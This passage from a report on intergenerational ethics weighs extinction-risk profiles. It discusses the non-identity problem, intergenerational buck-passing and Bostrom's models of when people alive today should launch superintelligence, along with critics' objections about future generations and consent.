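A much stricter approach sets a limit on the extinction risk that any generation may accept. *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives such limits from three obligations: to be fair to future people, to keep their options open and to let humanity finish what it has begun. All the limits are at or below one in 10²⁰. Both profiles far exceed these limits, so they cannot help us choose between the profiles.

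### What later people could complain about

If humanity dies out in the first century, the people alive at the time lose their lives. The people who would have lived in the fifth century never exist, so they don't lose anything in the same sense.

Even people who do exist later may be unable to say that an earlier choice made them worse off. Derek Parfit imagined a community that chooses a convenient energy policy over a safer one and buries its nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for several centuries. Eventually an earthquake releases the waste and kills thousands. But the choice of policy affected who met whom and which children were born, so the victims would never have existed under the safer policy. This is the non-identity problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes Parfit's analysis of it as central to the subject.

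For the same reason, people who face a 4.4% risk in the fifth century can't say that front-loading would have made them safer.

On a strict person-affecting view, only the risk to people who will exist whichever option is chosen matters. Unless the early danger brings them some benefit, these people should prefer a 4.4% risk to a 30% one, even if accepting the higher risk would make all later centuries safe.

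Many philosophers reject this view because Parfit's community seems to have done something wrong, whoever its victims turn out to be. One explanation, from the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli, is that although we know little about what future people will want, they will almost certainly have the same basic physical needs as we do. He therefore holds living people responsible for avoidable damage to the resources that meet those needs, and thinks it is wrong to impose risks on future people without a good enough reason. If he is right, a generation that could end a lasting danger without unreasonable sacrifice needs a good reason for passing it on, even though passing it on keeps everyone's risk equal.

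### Why each generation would rather postpone

Suppose humanity faces a risk of 4.4% per century, and any generation could take a single 10% risk that would lower the danger to 1% per century from then on. If the first generation does this, humanity can expect to complete 90 centuries instead of 22. But a generation that cares only about its own survival will refuse, because 10% is more than 4.4%. Every later generation would prefer an earlier one to have taken the risk, but each has the same reason to refuse it, so every generation faces the same 4.4% risk.

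The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls this kind of situation the "pure intergenerational problem". In his idealised version, generations do not overlap, each cares only about what happens in its own time, and each can affect later generations but not earlier ones. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, he concludes that "buck-passing is thus the default position". Each generation will probably produce too many goods that benefit it and burden later generations, and too few that do the reverse. Gardiner calls the first kind "front-loaded" because their benefits come early, but in this report's terms, a generation that chooses them postpones risk.

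This is harder to solve than an ordinary cooperation problem. Countries that share a fishery can punish one another for overfishing, but later generations can neither punish earlier ones nor repay them. The first generation also has no predecessors, so it gains nothing from a rule that every generation should make sacrifices for the next.

Real generations overlap, and parents care about their children and grandchildren. This makes the problem less severe for dangers a few decades away, but does much less to protect people several centuries from now.

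### When the people taking the risk get the reward

The incentive to postpone can disappear if a dangerous step would also help the people who take it. Bostrom studies a case like this in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

In his surgery analogy, the heart patient's disease corresponds to ageing, illness and the other ordinary causes of death, which kill about 170,000 people a day. Superintelligent AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing, but without it everyone alive today will eventually die. The patient's best decision depends on how much they dislike risk, how good life would be after the operation and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available, and the best decision about AI depends on similar considerations.

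His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps a 20-year-old's death rate and can expect about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When x is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 33%.

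The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. If life would be twice as good afterwards, one limit rises from 97% to 98.6% and the other from 33% to 67%.

This condition closely resembles the break-even formula for humanity's expected length, with a person's death rate in place of humanity's extinction hazard. An average of 40 remaining years implies a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the hazard of 0.1% a year in earlier examples. People who count only their own deaths therefore have much more reason to hurry.

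### How long people alive today should wait

If safety work lowers the risk over time, living people may do better to wait. Binder's rule applies again, but here the cost of waiting is that some of them die before the launch. If p₀ is the initial risk and safety work reduces it at a continuous yearly rate r, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table shows the waits that Bostrom's formula gives for different rates of safety progress.

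| Initial risk | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

(A fall of 5% a year removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year.) The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting less worthwhile and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

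Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level. After 8.8 years it is 32%, and launching then gives the average person a life expectancy of about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 45 years would reduce the risk to 5%, but life expectancy would be only about 460 years because two-thirds of the people alive today would have died before the launch.

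The best wait for humanity's survival is much longer. With a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 64 years, until the risk from launching is below 2%. Humanity would have a 92% chance of reaching safety, compared with 68% if it launched at the time best for people alive today. But about four-fifths of those people would die during the longer wait.

Bostrom adds several complications to the model. The next table shows how they change the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Each row after the second keeps the assumptions of the row above it.

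| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | 15 years | 23% |
| Life is also twice as good after the launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Each extra year of life also adds less value | 9.1 years | 31% |

Discounting makes a life of 1,400 years less attractive relative to the next few decades, so people have more reason to protect what they already have. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting can favour launching sooner, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. If life would be ten times as good afterwards, a 3% discount rate shortens the best wait from about eight years to about five months.

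In the last row, people are averse to gambles over the length and quality of their lives, to a degree typical of studies in health economics. In the simplest model, the same aversion lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%.

These calculations assume that superintelligence could be launched today and that safety work always progresses at the same rate. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once the real system exists. If so, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to pause at that point for some months or a few years.

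Better medicine would make waiting less dangerous for people alive today. If treatments were going to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. They might then prefer to wait the full 50 years.

Under the paper's basic model, the remaining wait gets shorter as time passes. If people should wait three years now, they should wait only two more a year later, because the risk will have fallen while the risk at which they should go ahead stays the same. One reader had suspected that the paper's advice would lead to endless delay, arguing that the recommended wait would still be three years because the average person would still have 40 years left.

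People could still delay the launch indefinitely, because they often give extra weight to immediate downsides and might put it off again each time the date arrived. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing.

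### Different interests among people alive today

Many people can expect far more or far fewer than the average of 40 remaining years. In the same example, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, someone who can expect 60 more years should want to wait about 15 years. Someone who can expect only eight should want an immediate launch, even if the initial risk were as high as 70%. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

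An equal risk of death can be unfair to some of the people who face it. Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If we give extra weight to the poor, the old and the sick, the best launch date is usually earlier than if we count everyone's interests equally.

This depends on whether old people really are worse off, given that they have already had more life. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at age 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug simply from having lived fewer years so far.

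Some people believe that a life is complete at around 70 and that later years add little. On this view, an early launch could take many important years from the young while giving the old little, so it would be fairer to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old age seems unattractive mainly when it brings illness, pain and loneliness, which he hopes superintelligence would help to remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds of them would trade a month or less.

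People's concern for their families may not change the result much, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might accept an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

The models also assume that everyone benefits if the launch succeeds, which several readers questioned. If a tenth of the population had 1,400 years left to live and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years, and launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But nine in ten people would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

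### Killing most people to help a few

The simplest model counts only the average number of years people live, so a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk can be interpreted this way. A reader objected that the model would then justify killing 97% of the population to give the remaining 3% about 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would find horrifying.

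The reader added that the original gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations. If 3% of people survive, they can have children and rebuild, but if the gamble fails, nobody can.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, on the model's assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out diminishing value and the distribution of benefits. He also suggested that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. On Fleurbaey's approach, this difference counts in favour of the gamble.

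The reader answered that the objection also applies to the more detailed models, with a lower percentage. In the example above, launching at a 32% risk is the best choice under the model. The difference between killing people and taking a risk might explain why killing 32% of the population outright would be worse, but it does not show that a 32% risk of killing everyone is acceptable.

### Future people and consent

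In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today. He calls the passage that sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless policies that seem to follow from his paper. Häggström also objects that the analysis focuses on how long and how well people live, when many of them also want humanity to continue after they die.

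In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments and voters already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

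Even a limited concern for future people can change the result considerably. Another reader suggested calculating how long living people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they could wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, which would halve the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. The first few years of extra delay would reduce their life expectancy only slightly, because it changes slowly near its highest point.

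The paper makes no policy recommendation. Bostrom points out that nobody fully controls the timing of AI and that attempts to change it could have harmful side effects. But readers may remember the striking numbers and forget this warning, as Häggström fears policymakers will.

Häggström also criticises the paper for not discussing consent. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Telling them that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

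A majority vote would still leave some people facing a danger they voted against. Older voters might impose a risk on younger people who would rather wait, or younger voters might choose a delay that many older people would not survive. These outcomes differ somewhat, because people who die of old age during a delay are not killed by a danger that others created.

People who have not been born cannot vote, and this affects the choice between the two risk profiles. Under the front-loaded profile, about five-sixths of the total extinction risk falls in the first century, when at least some of the people in danger could vote on whether to accept it. Under the even profile, only about an eighth falls in that century, and almost everyone who would face the rest cannot agree or refuse.
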